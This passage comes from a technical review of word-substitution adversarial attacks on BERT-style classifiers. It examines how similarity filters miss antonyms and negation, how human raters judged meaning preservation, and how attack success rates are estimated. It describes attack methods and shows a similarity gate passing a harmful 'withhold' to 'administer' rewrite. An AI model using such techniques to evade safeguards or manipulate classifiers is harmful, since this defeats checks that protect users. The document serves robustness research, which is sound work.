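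Dictionary antonyms are nevertheless rare in finished attacks. Chiang and Lee found none among the roughly 49,500 replacements TextFooler made when attacking BERT on news topics, and 21 among about 132,000 on IMDB film reviews. Eight of BAE's 2,380 replacements on news were antonyms. This count probably misses swaps such as "impossible" to "conceivable", because the dictionary opposite of "impossible" is "possible". The antonym experiment therefore tests what the filter can detect and does not estimate how often attacks reverse a meaning. For that purpose, the scores of the random words may matter more, since about nine in ten of TextFooler's replacements fell into the "anything else" group.

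An earlier test produced better results for the encoder. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, attacked the filter itself by trying to replace at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score above a threshold. At any threshold, ordinary attacks with WordNet synonyms succeeded more than twice as often as these antonym attacks. Morris concluded that the Universal Sentence Encoder was an effective filter and better than BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word.

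The comparison favours the encoder in two ways. Many words have synonyms but no antonym, so the antonym attack would succeed less often even with a filter that accepted everything. Morris also treated the synonym swaps as valid, but the PWWS count shows that most swaps from WordNet can have the wrong sense. His own test on sentence pairs was less encouraging. On ordinary pairs of questions, the encoder scored a true paraphrase higher than a non-paraphrase about 83% of the time. On PAWS, a collection of pairs that share nearly all their words, it did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

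### Why opposites get similar vectors

Many programs learn word vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. Because "hot" and "cold" both appear near words such as "water", "weather" and "too", their vectors must both give those neighbours high probabilities. In a common design, the program scores each possible neighbour by multiplying its vector with the word's vector, then converts the scores to probabilities. If two words had the same neighbours in the same proportions, the training objective would not favour giving them different vectors.

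Antonyms and synonyms both differ slightly in the words that appear near them. People write "ice cold" and "red hot", which keeps the vectors for "cold" and "hot" a little apart, but they also write "strong tea" and rarely "powerful tea". A small gap between two vectors therefore shows that the words are used in somewhat different contexts, but not whether they are synonyms or antonyms.

The same thing can happen with whole sentences if an encoder learns which texts belong together. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) compared 60 encoders on 1,000 Reddit sentences, each with several minimally edited versions. In one sentence, they replaced "illegal" with "illegitimate", "legal" or "not illegal". Because some encoders give high similarity scores to almost any pair, the researchers adjusted each result for the encoder's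 average score on random pairs.

How encoders scored antonyms and negations depended largely on their training data. Encoders trained only to match questions with answers gave a sentence and its negation high similarity scores. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this is because both can be valid answers to the same question. Nearly all the encoders trained on paraphrases and on pairs labelled as contradictory gave antonyms and negations much lower scores. A third group was trained on 1.17 billion pairs of every kind, only 0.24% of which came from the data with contradictions. Most of these encoders scored a negated sentence as closer to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym.

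### How little one word weighs in a sentence vector

Even an encoder with perfect word vectors could miss an antonym, because a single word is a small part of a sentence. To estimate the size of this effect with a simple model, suppose a sentence has *n* words whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and the sentence vector is their average. We then replace one word with another whose vector has cosine *c* to the old one and is orthogonal to the rest.

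To find the similarity of the two averages, multiply them together. Each of the *n* − 1 unchanged words contributes 1 and the swapped pair contributes *c*, so the product is (*n* − 1 + *c*)/*n*². Each average has length 1/√*n*, and dividing by both lengths gives

similarity = (*n* − 1 + *c*)/*n* = 1 − (1 − *c*)/*n*.

| Words encoded | Related word (*c* = 0.5) | Unrelated word (*c* = 0) | Exact opposite vector (*c* = −1) |
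|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.867 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 200 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

In a 200-word review, replacing a word with one whose vector points the opposite way would still leave a similarity of 0.99. Morris says some attacks compare only a window around each change because of this dilution. Even with a 15-word window, TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 would reject a single swap only if *c*, the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors, were below about −0.83. Adding a word also has little effect. If "not" has a vector perpendicular to the others, inserting it into a 20-word sentence gives a similarity of √(20/21), or 0.976.

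In one of Morris's examples, dilution and the closeness of opposites both keep the score high. The attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old" in a 22-word film review, and the encoder scored the result at 0.92. In the simple model, three exactly opposite vectors would have given 0.73. A score of 0.92 corresponds to an average *c* of about 0.41, as if the antonyms were loosely related words. A different edit of the same review replaced "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror" and scored 0.96, which corresponds to an average *c* of about 0.55. On average, each antonym lowered the score only slightly more than each synonym did.

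Real encoders can give higher or lower similarities than this model predicts. Words in the same sentence tend to have related vectors, which makes a single change even harder to detect. If every pair of words in the sentence has cosine *r*, and the new word also has cosine *r* with each word that stays, the similarity becomes 1 − (1 − *c*)/(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*). With 20 words and *r* = 0.2, an unrelated substitute gives a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.95.

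Most modern encoders recompute each word's vector from the words around it instead of averaging fixed word vectors. One change can therefore alter the contribution of every other word, and training can give some words more weight than others. When Chiang and colleagues averaged ordinary word vectors, a sentence and its negation had nearly identical vectors, much closer than those of a sentence and its version with a synonym. Almost all the trained encoders, by contrast, gave a lower similarity score when the negation fell on the main verb than when it fell elsewhere. A plain average cannot reflect the position of "not" because it ignores word order.

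### A score that mostly followed the number of changes

The simple model predicts that similarity will fall steadily as more words change, and TextFooler's original results fit this. Jin and colleagues ran a linear regression in which the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in similarity scores on classification tasks, and 97% on tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took this as a sign that the similarity score and the share of words changed were both useful measures of how much an attack had altered a text.

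It also means that the similarity score added little to a count of the changed words. The published averages cover 15 combinations of classifier and dataset. A line fitted to them explains about 92% of the variation in similarity using only the percentage of words changed, without information about which words changed or what replaced them. Similarity drops by about 0.018 for each extra percentage point of changed words. For the attack on BERT with news stories, where 22% of the words changed, the line predicts a score of 0.58, and the reported score was 0.57.

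The two percentages are close, which suggests that the original regression also used averages. Scores for single texts would almost certainly scatter more. Every substitute had also passed the same word-level and sentence-level checks, so there was less variation in quality for the score to reflect. The regression therefore can't prove that the encoder ignores meaning, but it shows that a high average similarity in a table of attack results mostly means the attack made few edits.

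The scale of those averages is uncertain too. If 0.57 is a cosine, it is far below both TextFooler's threshold and the scores Chiang and Lee measured when they put random common words into similar stories. If Jin and colleagues reported 1 minus the angle, as their released code computes it, 0.57 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.91, which fits the other results much better.

### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

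Text embedding models, the successors of these sentence encoders, are now used in search engines and in the retrieval systems that supply documents to chatbots. They handle negation better than the models of 2019, but many still make the same mistake. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested whether eight open models scored a close paraphrase of a sentence higher than the sentence's negation. On average, they did so in 77% of cases, compared with 73% for two older encoders.

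A harder, three-choice test combined antonyms with negation. For instance, a model had to recognise that "not bad" is closer to "good" than to "bad". The eight newer models averaged 59% and the two older ones 33%, the same as guessing. A model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model scored highest, at 82%, but two others built on language models scored only 59% and 55%.

Cao then gave more weight to the dimensions of each vector that best separated paraphrases from negations. With 1,000 training examples, the eight models' average rose from 59% to 75%. The vectors evidently already contained information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains encoders on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

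In a larger comparison, antonyms caused about as many errors as negation. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converted sentences into graphs of their meaning, changed one element and generated new sentences from the graphs. Two people checked 200 of the results and agreed that nearly all had changed meaning. Across 29 embedding models, the version with an antonym scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did in 31% of cases, and the negated version did so in 29%. Swapping who did what to whom had the same effect in 21% of cases. The problem also affects models that match text with sound. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a request that excluded a sound was at least as close to the request for that sound as to a paraphrase of itself.

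These comparisons are harder than the task an attack's filter faces, because the paraphrases often use different words while the reversals keep nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) controls for this by matching how much wording the reversals and faithful rewrites share with the original. When both kept most of the original's words, the best two of nine encoder set-ups scored the faithful rewrite above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The weakest were no better than guessing. These matched figures are more relevant to attacks, whose edits also leave most of the text unchanged, but they come from only ten sentence pairs of each type and one annotator.

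Frias also tested a working system that used a similarity threshold to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The system caught none of 56 harmful changes. One of them replaced "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about a study drug and scored 0.96, when the system required only 0.60. The system also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so the threshold was plainly too low. But even the best threshold for the test data would have been right only 58% of the time, averaged over harmful and faithful rewrites.

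Choosing a threshold is still difficult with a better encoder. In Frias's tests, the best threshold for the same encoder differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few. Attacks change two words in one text and twenty in another, so a fixed threshold strict enough to catch a single antonym would also reject many texts with several harmless synonyms.

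## Asking readers whether the meaning survived

A similarity threshold stands in for a reader's judgement, so one way to choose it is to ask readers. In their 2020 re-evaluation of two attacks, Morris and colleagues had people rate whether successful edits preserved the meaning, then looked for thresholds strict enough that people would generally agree it was preserved.

They ran TextFooler against BERT on one-sentence film reviews from MR, longer film reviews from IMDB, and business reviews from Yelp. They also ran an older attack, GeneticAttack, against an LSTM on IMDB. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced GeneticAttack, which is designed to imitate natural selection. It makes 60 copies of a text and replaces one word in each with a close neighbour among the counter-fitted vectors. If no copy changes the prediction, it combines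 pairs of copies word by word, favouring those that moved the model furthest towards the wrong label, and replaces another word in each combination. It continues for up to 20 rounds. It uses a language model to screen out substitutes that fit badly with the words around them, but it doesn't use a sentence encoder to compare the result with the original.

### What the raters saw

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues drew 100 claimed successes at random. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each one. They saw the original and edited texts side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed requiring an average rating of at least 4 (agree)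 for each edit.

Readers' ratings of how well the meaning survived averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's edits and 2.70 for GeneticAttack's. TextFooler scored 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp, all well below 4. One of its MR edits changed praise for a film's makers from "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and few readers would disagree with the new label.

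Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler scored higher than GeneticAttack because it uses a sentence encoder. GeneticAttack also rewrites more of each text. In its designers' tests, it replaced 14.7% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with about 6% for TextFooler.

The workers often disagreed. On average, the most popular answer for a text received 5.1 of the ten votes. If ten people chose at random among five answers, the most popular would receive about 3.8 votes on average, so the ratings are informative, but the average rating for any one text is imprecise. If ratings of the same text typically differ from their mean by one point, the average of ten ratings is accurate only to within about 0.6 points. The researchers accepted only workers with a long record of approved tasks, and wrote that in future they would also include easy questions with known answers to catch careless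 raters.

### Why "similar" is an easier question

Earlier checks had produced much better scores by asking whether the two texts were similar. TextFooler's designers reported 0.91 for MR sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, while Morris and colleagues' 3.37 converts to 0.59. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and interpreted the average of 2.23 as a small perceived difference. That average converts to 0.59, and the later rating of the same attack converts to 0.43.

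Two 20-word sentences that share 19 words are similar in an obvious sense, even if the one different word reverses the meaning, so a rater who calls them similar is correct. Morris and colleagues therefore warn against Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, which runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". They instead use a statement about the effect of the changes, so the shared words count for less.

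Highlighting the changed words probably lowers scores too, because someone skimming a 200-word review can otherwise easily miss one altered word. It may also make raters too strict, if they compare the marked words in isolation and forget how little they matter to the passage. The studies differed in question wording, highlighting, raters and sometimes victim models. Morris and colleagues reported no test that varied the wording alone, so the size of its effect is unknown.

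An edit that readers rate poorly for meaning also isn't necessarily a false positive, because a long review can stay clearly negative even after the attack garbles a dozen of its words. When Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 reviews edited by GeneticAttack, 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment.

### What an average rating leaves open

An average rating does not show how many edits failed. TextFooler's 3.28 could come from texts that all scored about 3.3, in which case none would reach the required 4. It could also come from a mixture in which 76% of the texts scored 4 and the rest scored 1. In general, if a share *p* of the texts score at least 4 and no text can score below 1, the mean is at least 4*p* + (1 − *p*). Therefore

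*p* ≤ (mean − 1)/3.

For GeneticAttack, the largest possible share is 57%. The smallest is zero for both attacks.

A later study shows how much an average rating can leave out. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, collected ratings of TextFooler's edits to 603 film reviews and 1,800 customer reviews from Trustpilot. They coloured the changed words and asked raters how close each edited text was to its original. Unlike in the earlier ratings, a low score means the texts were close.

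| Rating | Film reviews | Trustpilot reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very close) | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 24% | 37% |
| 4 | 14% | 20% |
| 5 (very different) | 19% | 5% |
| Mean | 2.94 | 2.82 |

The mean scores for the film and Trustpilot reviews are nearly equal, but raters gave the worst score to four times as large a share of the film reviews. Most pairs had only one rater, so some of the extreme scores may reflect a harsh or hasty rater. Where three people rated the same pair, all three agreed on 14% of the film reviews and 7% of the Trustpilot reviews.

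These ratings cannot be converted into false positives either, because the Trustpilot classifier predicted whether the reviewer was a man or a woman, which a reader often cannot tell from the text. Closeness to the original still matters, because someone who wants to hide their gender from a classifier needs the rest of the review to keep its meaning.

Asking raters to sort texts into categories gives the share in each directly. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges sorted edited texts from an attack on fact-checking models and found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Sorting the texts let the attack's developers look for separate causes. They suspected that a language model's substitutes had changed the meanings and that deleting words had produced much of the nonsense. Nearly all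 the texts came from attacks on a model trained to resist such edits, and attacks on robust models tend to produce a larger share of invalid successes.

Developers sometimes ask a language model, instead of human readers, whether the meaning survived. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, which labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly. The paper also used GPT-4o's answers to measure whether edited reviews had kept their meaning. Its own attack scored 66.2%, and four rival attacks scored between 60.6% and 66.1%.

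### From ratings to thresholds

Morris and colleagues next used ratings to set TextFooler's two thresholds, starting with the one for word similarity. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors, in steps of 0.02, and used the average answers to choose a minimum similarity of 0.90. This limits the angle between two word vectors to about 26 degrees, compared with 60 degrees in the original attack.

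With the word threshold fixed, the researchers generated attacks at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 outputs per setting. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, so the researchers adopted that value. They measured sentence similarity with a version of BERT tuned on human similarity ratings, so their threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878, which is based on a different encoder.

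Raters judged word pairs before an attack had chosen among them, but they judged sentences from finished attacks. The sentence ratings therefore reflected an attack's tendency to select changes that its filter wrongly accepts. This makes the sentence threshold better calibrated than the word threshold, but it also makes the sentence threshold dependent on the victim model used in the test.

The researchers also added LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted. LanguageTool had found that half of TextFooler's outputs contained more errors than the original text. One of these outputs changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick".

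### What the stricter attack could still find

TFAdjusted checks every candidate during the search, so it can try another substitute when one fails. Even so, its success rate on MR was 10.6%, compared with 86.6% for TextFooler. If BERT's clean accuracy was 86.0%, as in TextFooler's original test, its accuracy under attack would be about 12% with TextFooler and 77% with TFAdjusted.

The table adds the other datasets, including MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but more varied sentences. Each of the last three columns gives TFAdjusted's success rate with one of its three checks removed.

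| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

Removing the word threshold raised the success rate the most, by 42 to 73 points. Removing the sentence threshold raised it by 18 to 31 points, and removing the grammar check raised it by less than 2. On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold was slightly more successful than TextFooler, which required a word similarity of at least 0.5. A sentence threshold of 0.98 therefore offered almost no protection by itself on long reviews. It offered more protection on the one-sentence MR reviews, as one would expect if a single word counts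 for less in a longer text.

Average ratings rose to 4.18 on MR, 4.06 on IMDB and 3.94 on Yelp. The edits also became harder to spot. Workers saw a mix of original and edited MR reviews and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's edits and 58.8% with TFAdjusted's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The paper's appendix also shows what TFAdjusted did with each of the ten randomly chosen MR reviews. It found no acceptable edit of the review in which TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The altered sentence still opens by describing the film as "a ho-hum affair", so a reader might still label it negative while saying that its meaning had changed. TFAdjusted also failed on a review in which TextFooler had changed a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue into one "pompous enough" to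 leave it sizzling with plots.

TFAdjusted succeeded on only one of the ten. TextFooler had changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed the phrase to "clever traits" instead. BERT's prediction went from 61% negative to 57% positive, so its confidence was low even before the change.

Loose filters had also misled researchers about which search method was better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the one Morris and colleagues cite for GeneticAttack, but its filter was also looser. When they ran both search methods on MR with TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's method had the higher success rate, 95.0% compared with 91.1%. With the strict constraints, its rate was still higher, 12.0% compared with 10.6%, though it needed far more queries.

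The source of the substitutes matters even more. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) set all their similarity thresholds at 0.9 and attacked BERT on MR with the same simple search each time. The success rate was 20.6% with counter-fitted vectors, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. They applied a word-level threshold only to the counter-fitted vectors because they assumed that words from a curated database would be similar enough. Chiang and Lee later found that most WordNet substitutes had the wrong sense, which makes that assumption doubtful.

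### The valid edits below the threshold

TFAdjusted's low success rates may make BERT look more robust than it is. A threshold based on average ratings discards every edit that scores below it, including edits that readers would accept. Suppose the outputs that score between 0.95 and 0.98 have an average rating of 3.5. Half of them might average 4.5 and the other half 2.5, but a threshold of 0.98 removes them all. The threshold would discard few good edits if similarity scores separated them from bad ones, but the scores of valid and invalid swaps overlap heavily.

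One of the ten MR reviews may be an example. It warns off viewers who dislike religious films, then says the film "could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", which moved BERT's prediction from 99% negative to 87% positive. The two words are close in meaning here, and the edit arguably exposed a real error. TFAdjusted reported a failure on this review.

If an attack counts as a real success only when readers accept the meaning, the published averages are compatible with a wide range of real success rates. TextFooler's successes on MR had a mean score of 3.37, so at most 79% of them could have averaged 4 or more. Its real success rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 68%. Counting the texts that reached 4 would narrow the range, and Morris and colleagues released the survey data needed for that count.

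The successful edits from TFAdjusted, the strict attack, need the same check. Their mean rating of 4.18 on MR shows only that more than 18% of them averaged at least 4, since the rest could all have been just below 4. TFAdjusted may therefore accept some bad edits as well as reject good ones.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) came from the same research group and cites the group's recommendations, but uses looser thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences. Its attack, A2T, also changes at most 10% of the words. A2T succeeded against BERT on 20.9% of MR reviews and 42.9% of IMDB reviews, two to three times TFAdjusted's rates. The thresholds may not explain the whole gap, because the encoders and search methods also differed. The paper reports no human ratings of A2T's edits, so it is unclear whether the extra successes were valid.

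In the notes to their code, Morris and colleagues defend the 0.98 threshold as preserving meaning "without being overly restrictive", but their survey did not measure how many valid edits it rejects. More generally, they advise researchers to derive thresholds from human ratings, and TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* repeats this advice.

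### Rules for particular kinds of bad edit

Another way to use ratings is to find out which kinds of edit readers dislike and forbid those. Tonni and colleagues examined three kinds in their Trustpilot data:

- Changes to names, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain". These occurred in 100 of the 1,800 reviews.
- Replacements with a grammatical form that the original word could not take, such as "technician" for "technical". These occurred in 598 reviews.
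- Words from other languages, such as the French "lois" for "bill". These occurred in 22 reviews.

Only changes to names had a statistically significant link with the ratings, making a review's score about 0.3 points worse on the five-point scale. The three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so most of what readers disliked had other causes. None of the three includes replacing a word with a plausible English word that has the wrong meaning, such as "just" for "hardly".

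Tonni and colleagues nevertheless added a rule against each kind to TextFooler and again attacked the 449 reviews rated 4 or 5. New raters scored the new version closer to the original in 247 cases, or 55%. The average rating for the whole collection improved from 2.82 to 2.54.

That improvement probably overstates the effect of the rules. The researchers used the new version where it scored better and kept the old one where it did not, so the average could not fall. They had also selected reviews with unusually bad scores, most of them from a single rater, and a second rater would often have scored the same text better. Collecting new ratings of the old versions would have shown how much of the gain came from the rules.

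The film reviews in the study came from Tonni, Faustini and Dras's *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, in which raters judged how likely it was that a computer had altered each text. Those raters found 69% of the edited reviews unsuspicious, but raters who could compare the edited reviews with the originals put only 42% in the two categories closest in meaning. An edited text can read naturally and still differ in meaning from the original, so testing for naturalness cannot replace asking about meaning.

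### Training on flipped texts under their old labels

False positives become mislabelled examples when developers add successful attacks to a classifier's training data, as TextFooler's designers did. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) makes the same point about adversarial training in general and proposes replacing the label inherited from the original text with the class probabilities that an already adversarially trained model assigns.

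Such examples can do harm because training can heavily penalize the model for a correct answer. The usual penalty for one example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the label in the training set. Suppose an edit turns a negative review positive, and the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.99. If the training set keeps the old label, *p* is 0.01 and the penalty is 4.6. With the correct label, the penalty would be 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest against the correct answers to which the model gave the highest probability. The model can reduce the penalty by relying less on the changed word, which is often the word that decides the label.

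Morris and colleagues tested how training on these altered reviews affects accuracy on MR. Starting from 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful edits and TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set to a separate copy of the training data, trained BERT on each copy for ten passes and repeated this with five random starting points. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews and TFAdjusted's raised it slightly, though neither effect was large.

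The sets of examples differed in size as well as quality, so the test does not isolate the effect of quality. TextFooler's edits made up 43% of the enlarged training data, while TFAdjusted's made up only 8%. A random sample of 825 TextFooler edits would have made a fairer comparison.

Neither set made BERT significantly more robust when the researchers attacked it again. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding 1,000 of GeneticAttack's examples, even though their model learned to classify nearly all of them as labelled. TextFooler's designers had reported a gain, but Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suggest that the gain could have come from comparing single models.

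Yoo and Qi ran a better controlled comparison. They trained some models on examples from A2T and others on examples from a variant that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, and aimed for the same number of examples from each. Training on A2T examples changed BERT's test accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.5 points on four datasets. Training on the variant's examples lowered it on all four, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Yoo and Qi infer that false positives among the variant's examples caused the difference, but they did not have readers check the labels.

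Their attack results offer some indirect support. On all four datasets, RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, was less vulnerable than BERT to ordinary A2T but more vulnerable to the variant. On IMDB, A2T succeeded on 34.3% of reviews against RoBERTa and 42.9% against BERT, while the variant succeeded on 81.5% and 76.6%. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa is better at detecting when an edit has changed the correct answer, so the variant counts more of RoBERTa's correct predictions as errors.

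Training on A2T examples improved robustness. It cut A2T's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%, and TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%. On MR, however, TextFooler's rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%. If many of TextFooler's successes on MR are false positives, no sound training method should be able to remove them.

Such training does not necessarily make a model ignore real changes of meaning. Chen and colleagues tested a BERT model trained with A2T on MNLI and found that synonym attacks succeeded 22% of the time, down from 37%, while the success rate of antonym attacks stayed at about 57%. The earlier method, which had raised BERT's antonym figure to 63%, replaces words at random with their neighbours and does not check the resulting sentence. A2T requires the same word similarity of 0.8, but it also checks the whole sentence and changes at most a tenth of the words.

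## Estimating valid attacks from single word swaps

Judging a whole edited text is slow, especially a long review with a dozen altered words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had readers judge one replaced word at a time, then calculated how often every replacement in an attack would be acceptable. Readers accepted few of the swaps. In that paper, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the successes of four attacks on BERT did not preserve the meaning. A five-page version appeared in 2023 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, as *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks*.

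### Where the substitutes come from

One of the four attacks was TextFooler. The other three get their substitutes from a dictionary or from BERT itself.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word, PWWS finds the WordNet synonym that most lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label. It scores the word by multiplying this drop by a weight that is larger for words the model relies on more, then replaces words, starting with the highest score, until the prediction changes. It has no similarity filter. The original program also swapped names and numbers for ones common in texts of the other classes. In one film review, "i gave this movie 1/10" became "i gave this movie 7", and the prediction changed from negative to positive, although the reviewer still begs people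 not to watch the film.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in the input and takes BERT's 48 most probable words for that position. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the word, takes BERT's 50 most probable words, and drops those that are a different part of speech or that lower the sentence similarity too far. Both attacks also filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks.

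Hauser and colleagues ran TextAttack's versions of these attacks, which differ from the originals. TextAttack's recipes for BERT-Attack and BAE have no antonym filter. For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues discarded outputs with low sentence similarity, using thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for data like IMDB, but TextAttack's recipe requires only 0.2 for every dataset. That allows an angle of up to 78 degrees between the vectors of the original and altered sentences.

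BAE's code limited the angle to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. TextAttack's developers converted this limit to 0.936, which is correct if the angle is divided by π, but their recipe applies the number to the cosine, which allows 21 degrees. The recipe is stricter in one respect, because it compares each candidate with the original text, whereas BAE's code compared it with the previous version.

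BERT splits rare words into pieces. Garg and Ramakrishnan kept only whole words as candidates for BAE, but TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* also accepts pieces. If the 2021 code did the same, some of BAE's substitutes were not words, and Hauser and colleagues warned their raters to expect fragments. The ratings for BAE and BERT-Attack may therefore be worse than they would have been with the designers' own programs. The ratings for PWWS may be better, because TextAttack's version does not swap names and numbers.

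### What readers thought of the swaps

The victim models were BERT classifiers for AG News, a set of news stories sorted into four topics, and for Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Hauser and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset.

For each attack, ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 swaps in context. These five workers saw an 11-word text fragment before and after the change, with the changed word highlighted. They rated the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 means "somewhat agree".

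In a trial run with word pairs, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added an explanation and test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the test pairs.

| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Mean rating in context | Swaps rated above 5 in context | Estimated share of attacks that are valid |
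|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS's ratings fell the most when readers saw the context. Its mean rating was 3.83 for isolated word pairs, almost the same as TextFooler's 3.88, but only 2.70 for fragments. Hauser and colleagues explain that a WordNet synonym is often related to the original word in a way that doesn't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee later counted many wrong-sense substitutes, which is consistent with this explanation. BAE had the worst ratings of the four attacks, even though its sentence filter was the strictest.

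### From one swap to a whole attack

Call a swap valid if its average rating is at least 5, and an attack valid if every swap in it is valid. If each swap is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, two swaps are both valid with probability *p* × *p*, and *i* swaps are all valid with probability *pⁱ*. For TextFooler, *p* is 0.24:

- one swap: 24%
- two swaps: 0.24² = 5.8%
- three swaps: 0.24³ = 1.4%

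Attacks change different numbers of words, so the last step is to average over those numbers. If *fᵢ* is the share of successful attacks that change exactly *i* words, then

estimated share of valid attacks = *f*₁*p* + *f*₂*p*² + *f*₃*p*³ + …

Most of this sum comes from attacks that swap one or two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, 11% of the successful attacks on AG News changed one or two words, compared with 26% on Yelp. If all of that 11% had changed a single word, they would add 2.6 points to the estimate for AG News. The longer attacks would add at most 1.2, so the estimate could be no higher than 3.8%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 7% for Yelp. The published figure for TextFooler, 4%, is between these two maximums.

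With only 100 rated swaps, the 95% interval for TextFooler's *p* runs from about 17% to 33%. For an attack with three swaps, that range becomes 0.5% to 3.7%.

The estimate also depends heavily on how many words an attack changes. TextFooler replaced about nine words in an average AG News story. If readers had accepted 90% of its swaps, 39% of nine-swap attacks would have counted as valid.

### When swaps are not independent

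The independence assumption is false because an attack chooses each swap in a text that its earlier swaps have altered. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, because they expect readers to be less willing to accept several changes together, even if each is acceptable alone. That is plausible, since small shifts in meaning can add up.

They also point out that every attack except PWWS selects the final swap to maximise sentence similarity, so that swap tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Suppose the first of two swaps has a 10% chance of being valid and the second has a 38% chance. The average is still 24%, but both are valid only 3.8% of the time, compared with the 5.8% obtained by squaring the average.

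The same fact has the opposite effect on attacks that change one word, because their only swap is also their last. Suppose a fifth of attacks change one word and the rest change six. Last swaps then make up a fifth of all swaps. If 40% of last swaps and 20% of the others are valid, the overall rate is again 24%. The formula puts the share of valid attacks at 4.8%, but the true share is 8.0%.

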